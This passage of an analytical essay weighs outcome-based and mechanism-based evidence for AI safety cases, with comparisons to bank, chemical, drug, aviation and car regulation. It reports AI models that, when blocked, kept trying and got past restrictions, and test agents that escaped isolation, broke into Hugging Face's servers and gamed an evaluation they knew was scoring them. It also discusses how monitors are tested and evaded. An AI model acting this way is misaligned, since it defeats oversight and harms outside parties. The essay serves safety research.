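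The critique is a problem for realists too, because Lucas argued that even the true equations could change when the policy did. His remedy was to study the decisions behind the equations, and he showed that this could make a large difference. Under his assumptions, an investment tax credit that firms know is temporary has about 4.5 times the effect of one they think is permanent, because they hurry to invest while it lasts. But the remedy requires a policy that follows a rule people understand, and Lucas saw no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of the effects of one-off measures. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that other economists later found Lucas's own strategy vulnerable to the same criticism.

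### Carrying causal knowledge to a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can apply an experimental result to a population in which they can't repeat the experiment. In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures how a treatment affects each age group, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, researchers can estimate the average effect in New York by weighting the effect in each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

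The same method applies to Model B. Suppose the safety team's experiments show that a blocked permission ends in a serious incident once in 2,000 times during long tasks and once in 10,000 times during short ones. A quarter of today's blocks occur in long tasks, so the average chance is

0.25 × 1/2,000 + 0.75 × 1/10,000 = 1/5,000,

which is the figure Model B already uses. If half of the stricter customer's blocks will occur in long tasks, the average rises to

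0.5 × 1/2,000 + 0.5 × 1/10,000 = 3/10,000.

With 20,000 blocks per 100,000 sessions, the forecast is 6 incidents instead of 4. If the regulator's limit is 5, this changes the decision, and the team can find that out before the customer runs any sessions.

The calculation is valid only if a block during a long task is as dangerous for the new customer as for existing ones. The team also has to know why the customers differ. In a variation on the example, the researchers never recorded age, only skill in the local language, which partly reflects age. If skill differs between the two cities because New Yorkers are older, the researchers need to adjust the result. If the ages are the same but New Yorkers learned the language earlier, adjusting would introduce an error. The same data fit both explanations, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that statistics alone can't show which formula to use.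 For the agent, the number of files in a project might indicate how difficult the work is, but some customers have more files because they prefer small ones.

The treatment may also affect the variable that the team uses for weighting. If the team classifies sessions as short or long by how long they lasted, extra blocks may turn short sessions into long ones. The team would then have to weight by the session lengths that occur under the new permissions, which it doesn't yet know. It could avoid this problem by classifying tasks before the agent starts.

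Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked is a claim that it is the same in both. If every mechanism is marked, the old experiments are no help. Researchers, as Pearl and Bareinboim put it, prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private," so a diagram like this would improve most safety cases.

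If a new customer uses the same agent, the diagram might need only two or three marks. A new version of the agent is much harder to mark, because retraining can change any part of the neural network and the developer would have to justify leaving any of the agent's dispositions unmarked. Causal knowledge is therefore more useful when users, tools or permissions change than when the model does. Even then, someone has to check that the assumptions still hold. According to Zou, a self-driving car must check them continuously while in use.

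### The cost of waiting

An instrumentalist who doesn't know which mechanisms have changed has to wait for incidents. If k incidents occur in the stricter customer's first 100,000 sessions, where Model A forecasts 2 and the simple form of Model B forecasts 4, that count is more probable under B than under A by a factor of

(4/2)^k × e^−(4 − 2) ≈ 0.135 × 2^k.

For three incidents the factor is 1.08, which is almost no evidence. A reviewer who chose B after three or more incidents and A after fewer would be wrong 32% of the time if A were true and 24% of the time if B were true.

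After a million sessions, Model A forecasts 20 serious incidents and Model B forecasts 40. A reviewer who chose A at 28 or fewer incidents and B at 29 or more would be wrong only about 3% of the time, whichever model is true. But if B is true, customers will have suffered about 40 serious incidents by then, 20 more than A forecast.

The reviewer can reach a decision sooner by checking the factor after every incident and stopping when one model is 20 times as well supported as the other. If B is true, that takes about 400,000 sessions and 16 incidents on average. If A is true, it takes about 450,000 sessions and 9 incidents. Closer monitoring can't reduce these numbers much further, because most of the evidence comes from the incidents themselves.

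A staged release gives better protection against a large surprise. The developer gives access to a few users first, and to more only if things go well. Suppose both models are wrong and the true rate for the stricter customer is 100 incidents per 100,000 sessions. The table shows the expected number of incidents in three stages, with a limit for each. If Model B is true, each stage has less than a 2% chance of reaching its limit.

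| Sessions in the stage | Incidents if A is true | Incidents if B is true | Incidents if the rate is 100 per 100,000 | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 6 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 20 | 500 | 31 |

At the surprising rate, the release would probably stop at the second incident, after about 2,000 sessions. Without a stopping rule, a million sessions at that rate would produce about 1,000 incidents. The early stages don't help distinguish Model A from Model B, but the factor-of-two difference between them matters less than a factor of 50.

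Staged release also has weaknesses. The earliest users are often employees or friendly customers, so moving to the next stage is another distribution shift. From the start, the developer should at least include the conditions it is worried about, such as strict permissions and long tasks. Some harm also takes time to appear. A password that the agent leaks in the first week may not cause trouble until an intruder uses it months later, after the agent has reached all users.

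### A model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI had a problem during a staged release that closely resembles the fictitious agent's. It had trained a model to work alone for very long periods and gave a limited number of its own staff monitored access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the system refused the model something, it often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the area OpenAI had confined it to. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures.

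In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for public posting. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past a restriction to do so. Both of the fictitious agent's explanations fit this case, since the conflict between instructions resembles Model A and getting past the restriction is what Model B describes.

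The episode counts against forecasts from past use. Anyone who had measured how often a blocked action led to trouble with earlier models would have forecast very little trouble with this one. OpenAI gives examples instead of rates, so the size of that error is unknown. The episode counts equally against the claim about mechanism that a blocked model stops, which had been broadly true of earlier models. A claim about safeguards also failed. OpenAI had many controls that approved or refused one action at a time, and the company found that a series of acceptable actions could add up to something nobody would have approved.

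OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring whole tasks. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as tasks got longer, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within bounds for longer. It then restored limited access. A realist would value the finding about remembering instructions more than the new tests, because OpenAI changed a suspected cause and saw the behaviour change.

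The staged release worked well here, though it couldn't undo everything. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries to the same benchmark cited it. If a customer's passwords had leaked, that would have been just as hard to reverse.

When OpenAI published this account on 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks of renewed use. That same day, its investigators linked its own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in came from tests of hacking ability, where OpenAI had not applied the same safeguards. A clean record in one setting can therefore be weak evidence about another, even within the same company.

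### A containment claim that was false

OpenAI said in its first public statement on the break-in, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". It had switched off the usual safeguards to see how capable the models were. Metz and Stone explain in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI accepted running without them because it intended the models to stay inside the test environment. The safety of the exercise therefore depended heavily on a single mechanism claim, that the agents could not get out.

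The agents did get out, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports, citing METR, that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

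The containment claim had some evidence behind it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the environment, and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. Containment tests usually show that the environment resists the attempts the testers thought of. The claim also needs to hold against attempts by more capable models, and the developer is running the evaluation because it doesn't know how capable they are.

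Still, OpenAI had good reason to doubt the claim weeks earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI then rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests, but the people in charge of the repair did not know the significance of what the other team had seen.

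Under the realist standard, the observation in May was an unanswered defeater, which left the containment claim unsupported. Under the instrumentalist standard, each escape was a precursor event, and a developer that counted them would have seen that the expected number, zero, was wrong. Applying either standard could have stopped the tests in time. The failure was partly due to poor communication, which is a reason to include claims about staff in the risk model.

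The incident counts mainly against the mechanism claim, but also against any forecast that relied on earlier tests having ended without harm to outsiders. It did not test OpenAI's published forecasts, which concerned ordinary use of ChatGPT and Codex. After the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. This is useful causal evidence because the model stayed the same. But a rate 100 times lower still produces ten times as many incidents if people use the system 1,000 times as much.

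The investigation also found something like Model C, in which hard tasks cause the incidents. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that impossible tasks lead agents to take greater risks. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task looks impossible, so it will be able to check whether risky behaviour falls.

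Anthropic had raised its risk rating partly because of incidents with its own models, while OpenAI responded mainly by changing its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists stricter isolation, a two-week pause in some training, and monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Staff must now pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

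### Replaying an incident with new safeguards

OpenAI has twice tested its improved monitoring on records of the incident. In August it concluded that the monitoring it had by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Business Today reports that in an October test, an expanded system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

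Replaying a known incident is worth doing, because a monitor that misses it clearly isn't good enough. But catching it is much weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the engineers knew what had happened. Similarly, Adams and Le Verrier could not count the motion of Uranus in favour of Newton's theory, because they had used that motion to work out where Neptune was. OpenAI says it used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved, and later versions may have benefited too.

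Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a monitor is good in general or merely good at recognising this incident. A generally good monitor would pass the replay 99% of the time and a narrow one 90%. Passing then raises the probability that the monitor is generally good only from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

Suppose a monitor is equally likely to be good or narrow, and that a good monitor would catch a new kind of incident 80% of the time and a narrow one 20%. If the monitor catches such an incident, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 80%.

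Agents in a recording also can't react to the new monitor, whereas real ones might notice it and change their approach. OpenAI tested its safeguards for the long-running model by running the model again instead of using a recording, but it cautions that the model did not always attempt the same things. A replay also doesn't show how anyone would respond to an alert. In May and June, OpenAI's staff and tools noticed warning signs, but the tests continued.

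An event in September was closer to a forecast test, because nobody could have designed the monitoring system around it. According to Business Today, a model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is one success, and outsiders don't know how many similar events the system missed. The event also counts against the containment claim, since the model got out again after OpenAI had tightened its isolation. OpenAI could get stronger evidence by forecasting what share of staged escapes its monitors will catch, then letting a red team that had no part in building the monitors choose the escapes.

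### When others respond to the safety case

The changes described so far would happen whether or not anyone wrote a safety case. Other changes are responses to the safety case or to the safeguards it describes, and the Lucas critique applies most directly to these.

Suppose a filter faces 1,000 attempts at misuse. Of these, 900 use a common trick that it catches 99% of the time, and 100 use an unusual one that it catches 60% of the time. It misses 9 + 40 = 49 attempts, so the developer reports that it stops 95%. Attackers who learn that the unusual trick works more often will switch to it. If all 1,000 attempts use it, the filter misses 400, about eight times as many, even though its catch rate for each trick hasn't changed.

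A forecast from the old total would fail badly. A realist who had measured the two tricks separately could have warned that misses might reach 40%, without predicting what attackers would choose. Knowing the mechanism is a real advantage here, but only for the tricks the developer has found. Lucas thought people in an economy usually adapt slowly, which gives forecasters some time, but attackers who share a working trick online probably adapt much faster.

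Ordinary customers may also respond to the safety case. A company that reads that the coding agent has passed a safety review might let the agent work on the company's main database for the first time. Incidents could then become more serious because the safety case persuaded customers to trust the agent with more important systems.

Evaluation awareness is a similar response by the AI model. OpenAI found very little of it in replayed chats, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned at length about how the test would score them. Some had read the public paper and code behind the test. OpenAI reports that most already had the answer they needed but concluded from the published description that the answer alone would not count, and that many continued the attack for that reason. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found the answer.

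A safety case that describes its tests in detail could have the same effect on later models that read it or are trained on it. Developers can show the details to a regulator but not the public, but then independent researchers can't check the tests. For attackers, a better approach is to measure the safeguards after attackers have had a chance to respond. The developer could give the safety case to a well-paid red team, let the team spend a few months looking for the weakest point, and base the forecast on how often the safeguards fail after that.

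## How regulators of banks, chemicals, medicines, aircraft and cars decide

Bank supervisors have compared risk models' predictions with actual results since the late 1990s, so banking is the longest trial of something like the instrumentalist standard. Regulators of chemicals, medicines, aircraft and cars combine results and explanations in other ways. Calling any of these approaches instrumentalist or realist is an interpretation.

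### The Basel backtest

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, its own money that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, lets a bank use its own risk model to calculate part of that capital if its supervisor approves. Every day the model produces a value-at-risk (VaR), a loss the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If the VaR is $10 million and the bank then loses $12 million in a day, that day is an exception.

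Supervisors count the exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, which is about a year. A correct model should produce an average of

250 × 0.01 = 2.5.

The actual count depends partly on luck. If the days are independent, the chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8.1%, and the chance of five or more is 10.8%.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) therefore sorts results into three zones. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the supervisor normally takes no action. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, and the supervisor usually raises its capital requirement by an amount that grows with the count. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, and the supervisor raises the requirement further or forbids the bank to use the model. The Committee's newer standard, *Internal models approach*, calls the yellow zone amber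 but keeps the same boundaries.

The next table shows how often models of different quality would fall in each zone, using probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Coverage is the share of days on which any loss stays within the VaR.

| True coverage | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
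| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test is poor at detecting moderately bad models. A model with 98% coverage has exceptions twice as often as it should, yet the bank still has a 44% chance of a green result. If losses follow a normal distribution, a model with 97% coverage gives a VaR about a fifth too low. The Committee acknowledged in 1996 that no single threshold would catch most bad models without rejecting many good ones. It still preferred a clear but imperfect test to relying only on supervisors' judgement.

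The size of the penalty follows from similar arithmetic. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and if losses are normally distributed, the correct VaR would be about 1.14 times as large. American banks in the green zone multiply their VaR by 3 to calculate capital. After five exceptions they must multiply it by 3.4, which is roughly 3 × 1.14, and after ten or more they must multiply it by 4. The supervisor can make this correction without knowing what is wrong with the model, because extra capital protects the bank whatever caused the error.

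### What the count missed before 2008

The backtest gave supervisors almost no warning of the financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined daily figures from five large American banks. Before June 2007, the banks' VaRs were typically about twice as high as they needed to be, and exceptions were rare. After that, exceptions were much too frequent and came in clusters. Yet over the whole period, four of the five banks had exception rates statistically consistent with 1%. Their models looked accurate on average because they had overestimated risk for years before badly underestimating it in the crisis.

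In an extreme case, UBS reported 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a news article from that year. A correct model would have averaged about 0.6. The 16 were the bank's first since 1998, and the long run without any was itself a sign of a bad model. A correct model should have produced about 20 exceptions between 1999 and 2006, and if the days were independent, the chance of none was about one in 500 million. But the Basel test puts zero exceptions in its green zone, because supervisors mainly worry about VaRs that are too low.

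Counting exceptions also ignores their size, so a loss just above the VaR counts the same as one 20 times as large. The finance scholar Philippe Jorion puts UBS's losses on mortgage securities in 2007 at $19 billion. *Exceptions to the rule*, an article for risk managers, concluded from the crisis that exceptions cannot predict which banks will get into trouble.

The models' design was part of the problem. Most of the five banks estimated tomorrow's losses by applying past price changes to their current holdings. They looked back about three years on average and added new price data about a month late, so their loss forecasts rose slowly when markets turned. The banks also included fees and commissions in their daily profits, so some trading losses went uncounted. Later rules excluded that income.

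O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' models with a simple statistical one that used only each bank's past profits and losses and reacted quickly to recent swings. The simple model had fewer exceptions during the crisis, though still too many, and they did not cluster. A supervisor who only wanted an accurate VaR might have preferred it. But it contained no information about the bank's holdings, so it couldn't show which ones were causing the risk and would have been useless to a trader deciding what to sell.

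### When supervisors ignore exceptions

In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, many banks' models failed at once. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of the largest American banks averaged 6.3 exceptions in the first quarter, about ten times the expected number. The resulting penalties would have raised banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion. Regulators first held the multipliers at their earlier values, then removed all exceptions between 6 and 27 March from the count.

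They argued that the exceptions reflected an unusual market more than bad models. To check this, Abboud and colleagues ran several standard models on a mixed portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Even the best had six exceptions in the same quarter. Higher capital requirements during a crash can also make the crash worse.

The comparison with other models makes this more convincing than an ordinary excuse. But it showed only that the banks' models were about as good as the alternatives, and a supervisor also needs to know whether they were good enough. Banks hold this capital for bad months, so a model that is accurate except in the worst months fails at much of its purpose. If regulators can drop the worst month from the record, that failure is also harder to detect from the count.

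### Sound models as well as accurate ones

The newer Basel standard adds a test of whether a model includes the main causes of a bank's gains and losses. For each trading desk, the bank calculates how much yesterday's holdings gained or lost today, once with its full pricing system and once with its risk model, which may leave out some market factors. The desk gets a green result if the two sets of figures have a rank correlation above 0.80 and similar distributions over 250 days. If the correlation is below 0.70, the desk can't use its own model to set capital.

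If a desk's model exaggerated its exposure to interest rates and left out Brazilian bonds, the errors could cancel in the exception count, but the model's daily gains and losses would probably not follow the real ones. The test is a small step towards the realist standard because it checks whether the model contains the right factors, though not why those factors move. Many banks don't yet face it. A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026) reports that the European Union has postponed its version of the new market-risk rules to January 2027.

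American bank regulators have long asked for both good reasoning and good results from models of all kinds. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, divided validation into three parts. The evaluation of conceptual soundness examines whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened, and ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products and markets change.

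The regulators also explained why good results are not enough. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the deposit insurer's copy of the 2011 text, warns that people may think a model is safe because decisions based on it have turned out well, and that users seldom question a result that benefits them. Its remedy is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people with enough influence to get the model changed. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide informed, objective criticism, but METR cannot make Anthropic change anything.

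Banks did not always follow this guidance. In January 2012, a unit of JPMorgan adopted a new VaR model that cut its reported VaR by about half. Staff ran the model partly by copying figures between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The unit's trades lost more than $6 billion that year. The bank's validation reviewers had approved the model while traders were under pressure to reduce VaR.

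The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance keeps all three parts of validation but treats each more briefly. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also gives banks more freedom. When evaluating a model's theory is impractical, they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. For an unimportant model, they may do little more than monitor its performance. Regulators therefore accept something close to the instrumentalist standard when little depends on the model, and expect more explanation as the stakes rise.

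The new guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, promises a request for information about banks' use of them. The market-risk rule is binding, however, and was still in force in August 2026. Under the eCFR's *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk* (2013), a bank must evaluate its model's conceptual soundness and backtest it on data not used to build it. The bank must also tell its regulator before it extends an approved model to a new line of business. A similar rule would be useful for AI developers whose customers keep changing.

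### Chemicals: a mechanism "if possible"

Companies sell far more chemicals than laboratories can fully test. Regulators therefore accept some predictions from computer models that estimate a chemical's toxicity from its molecular structure. In 2004, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed that a model for this purpose should have:

- a defined endpoint, such as whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria;
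- an unambiguous algorithm;
- a defined domain of applicability, meaning the kinds of chemical it covers;
- appropriate measures of how well it fits known data and predicts new data;
- a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

Only the last principle concerns mechanism, and it is optional. According to the OECD's 2007 guidance, a model can be useful to regulators even if nobody can explain why it works, but developers should still consider whether there is a plausible link between the structures in the model and the toxic effect, and record what they find. These principles remain in use, and in 2023 the OECD added a framework for assessing individual predictions. European chemicals law allows a prediction to replace a laboratory test only if the model is scientifically valid, the chemical falls within its domain, the result is adequate for the decision, and the company documents the method.

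Regulators can be this flexible because they can check many predictions cheaply. The Ames test, the standard laboratory test for mutations in bacteria, takes days. Chemicals also don't change from year to year or respond to the model, so an old test result is still good evidence. The domain principle addresses the problem in Friedman's feather example, since a model that works for one family of chemicals may be useless for another.

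ICH M7, the international guideline on mutagenic impurities in medicines, requires companies to use two models, one built from experts' rules about which structures damage DNA and the other from statistical patterns. If neither model finds a problem, regulators will normally accept that the impurity needs no Ames test. The expert rules contain some knowledge of mechanism, while the statistical model can capture patterns the experts missed. However, both may be based on the same test results, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent models.

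The main danger is that a model can score well overall while missing many of the harmful cases. In 2019, Masamitsu Honma and colleagues reported a trial of 17 models on about 12,000 chemicals whose mutagenicity results the developers had not seen. Accuracy reached about 80%, close to the rate at which laboratories agree with one another, and most of the models found more than half of the mutagens. But if 15% of chemicals are mutagens, a model that classifies every chemical as safe is 85% accurate and finds none of them. Regulators therefore need to know separately how often a model misses a toxic chemical.

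### Medicines: what randomisation adds

American law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations that a medicine works, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to know how. If the mechanism is unknown, the labelling rules require the manufacturer to say so. The label for lithium, which the Food and Drug Administration approved for mania in 1970, has carried this statement for decades.

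A randomised trial supports a claim about causes, even though relying on one looks like the instrumentalist standard. Suppose researchers use coin tosses to decide which of 1,000 patients receive a drug and which receive a placebo. The two groups will differ only by chance in age, severity of illness and every other cause of recovery, including causes nobody has thought of. If many more patients recover with the drug, the drug is probably the reason. In Woodward's terms, the coin toss is an intervention. The trial shows that the drug makes a difference without showing how.

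AI incident records usually lack such a comparison. If the coding agent's incident rate doubles after an update, the new version may be worse, or customers may be giving it harder work. In medicine, for example, many studies found less heart disease among women who had chosen to take hormones after menopause. But in 2002 a randomised trial of 16,608 women found more heart disease among those taking combined hormones, with 37 cases per 10,000 women a year against 30 with placebo. The women who chose hormones in the earlier studies were probably healthier to begin with.

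An AI developer could randomise too, by assigning each session to the old or the new version of its agent. It would need a little over a million sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 4 incidents per 100,000 sessions. The experiment could show that the update caused the rise, even if nobody knew how. It would be much less help with harm that spreads beyond the session, such as when the agent publishes an attack method that people then use against everyone.

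Trials can also mislead when they measure a substitute for the outcome that matters. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them encainide or flecainide, which the FDA had approved on evidence that they suppressed irregular heartbeats. In a later trial that measured deaths, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Irregular heartbeats were a good precursor of death, but suppressing them with these drugs made deaths more common. A developer that trains its agent until minor incidents disappear could make the same mistake.

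Trials can miss rare or slow harms. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. The painkiller Vioxx had been on sale for five years when its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 of 1,287 patients taking it and 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

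The FDA is willing to give more weight to a treatment's mechanism when there are too few patients for a trial. In November 2025, its leaders Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary described a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to very few people, such as a repair to one patient's faulty gene. Developers would have to identify the biological cause, show that the treatment reached its target, and report whether the patients improved. Results from so few patients can't show much on their own, so confidence depends heavily on how well scientists understand the disease.

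### Aircraft: evidence about the work

Butler and Finelli calculated that nobody can test software long enough to show that it meets the airliner target of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Engineers can combine measured failure rates for mechanical and electronic parts, but regulators judge software mainly by how carefully the developer wrote and checked it.

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept as a way to comply with their rules. The developer first works out how bad a software failure could be. Software whose failure could cause a crash is Level A and must meet 71 objectives, while Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, must meet 26. Developers must trace requirements down to the code and back, so that reviewers can find both missing functions and code that serves no stated purpose. For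 many Level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

The tests for Level A are demanding too. Suppose a program lowers the aircraft's nose when a sensor reading is high and the flaps are up. Testers must show that changing either the sensor reading or the flap position alone changes the decision, and they must do the same for every such decision in the program.

This process doesn't prove that the failure rate is one in a billion hours. The standard includes a warning against treating a software level as a failure rate. The approach arguably leans realist, since the evidence concerns what the program does and why it is there, but part of the confidence comes from long experience with similar methods. The process also depends on a fixed program that people can read. Developers can't trace a requirement such as "do not work around blocked permissions" to particular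 lines in a neural network.

The approach is weakest where the requirements are wrong. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Investigators found that the flight-control software could not handle a rare pattern of false sensor readings. They knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and a related model.

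The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, also involved a system that acted on false sensor readings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted movement of the tail within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, which pilots in the real emergencies had to deal with all at once. Even a perfect check of the code against its requirements could not have corrected Boeing's mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond.

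### Cars: safety cases that continue on the road

Rules for automated cars require evidence from both before and after release. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Manufacturers must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, undergo an audit of how they manage safety, and pass physical tests. After release, they must monitor the cars and report critical incidents to the approval authority. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which makes the safety case central to this arrangement.

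In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the aim that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It requires the government to monitor their performance, and makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold safety information in certain circumstances. The government has planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Its code of practice for trials already asks companies to write a safety case and publish a shorter version.

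UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, connects the two kinds of evidence more closely. It calls for safety performance indicators, each of which attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, or at least needs urgent investigation, even if nobody has been hurt.

For example, a developer might claim that its cars notice pedestrians too late to stop comfortably in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. It should then see fewer than 10 late detections in 100,000 encounters. If it sees 20, luck is a poor explanation, because even a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce 20 or more only about once in 300 times. The developer then has a defeater long before it could establish a death rate. For the coding agent, the indicator for the claim that staff answer every alarm within a day is even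 simpler: the number of alarms still open after 24 hours.

An indicator combines the two standards because it tests a claim about mechanism with a forecast that can fail. But nobody can attach an indicator to a danger that the safety case omits. Developers also choose the thresholds, and a lenient one can make a weak claim look well supported.

A product can behave better in a test than in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had programmed them to detect emissions tests from clues such as the movement of the steering wheel. The cars reduced their pollution during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by measuring emissions while the cars were being driven. The European Union later added road tests to its approval process.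 Volkswagen's engineers had to program this behaviour deliberately, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

Road results are useful only if companies report them honestly. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car did not respond to the crash as claimed. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and in 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report.

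### When regulators can rely on results

Regulators can rely mostly on outcomes when events are frequent, conditions are stable, losses have a limit, and people trust how events are counted. The table applies these conditions to the five fields.

| Field | Frequent events | Stable conditions | Bounded losses | Trusted counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trading | A new result every trading day | Until a crisis | Up to a point, because banks hold capital | Supervisors define exceptions and check the figures |
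| Chemical toxicity | Many cheap laboratory tests | Yes, for similar chemicals | Partly, if regulators can restrict use | Laboratories can repeat tests |
| Medicines | Common effects, but not rare ones | Mostly, if later patients resemble those in the trial | Partly, because trials begin with few people | Trial rules and independent checks |
| Aircraft software | No, for catastrophic failures | The program is fixed between approved changes | No | Independent accident investigators |
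| Automated cars | Crashes, but fewer deaths | Software and routes keep changing | Partly, if releases begin small | Mostly company reports |

Frequent results alone are not enough. Before 2007, banks had hundreds of results a year, but they came from calm markets. Losses could also grow larger than the rules assumed, and governments had to rescue banks whose capital ran out. Stable conditions matter less if a regulator can react before losses build up, which is why a bank's daily count is more useful than an annual one.

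A regulator can improve some of these conditions by defining incidents itself, obtaining the raw records, punishing false reports and limiting how many people use a new product. But catastrophes would still be too rare for it to estimate their rate by counting them, and AI has no equivalent of bank capital, a single reserve that absorbs losses from almost any error in a bank's risk model.

Ordinary chatbot misbehaviour meets the conditions fairly well, except that the count of failures is hard to trust, because the developer usually holds the conversations and runs the grader. Cases where a chatbot helps someone build a biological weapon fail two of the conditions, because they are rare and the losses are not bounded. Aircraft regulators face the same two problems, but they can read the program they are assessing.

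## What AI laws and company policies ask for now

The two main frontier AI laws in force in December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, require developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Neither requires anyone to check a developer's earlier risk estimates against the incidents that followed, so AI regulators have no equivalent of the Basel backtest. The EU comes closest to asking for a full risk model. It asks developers to explain how harm could happen and to estimate, in as little as one word, how likely it is.

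### The European Union

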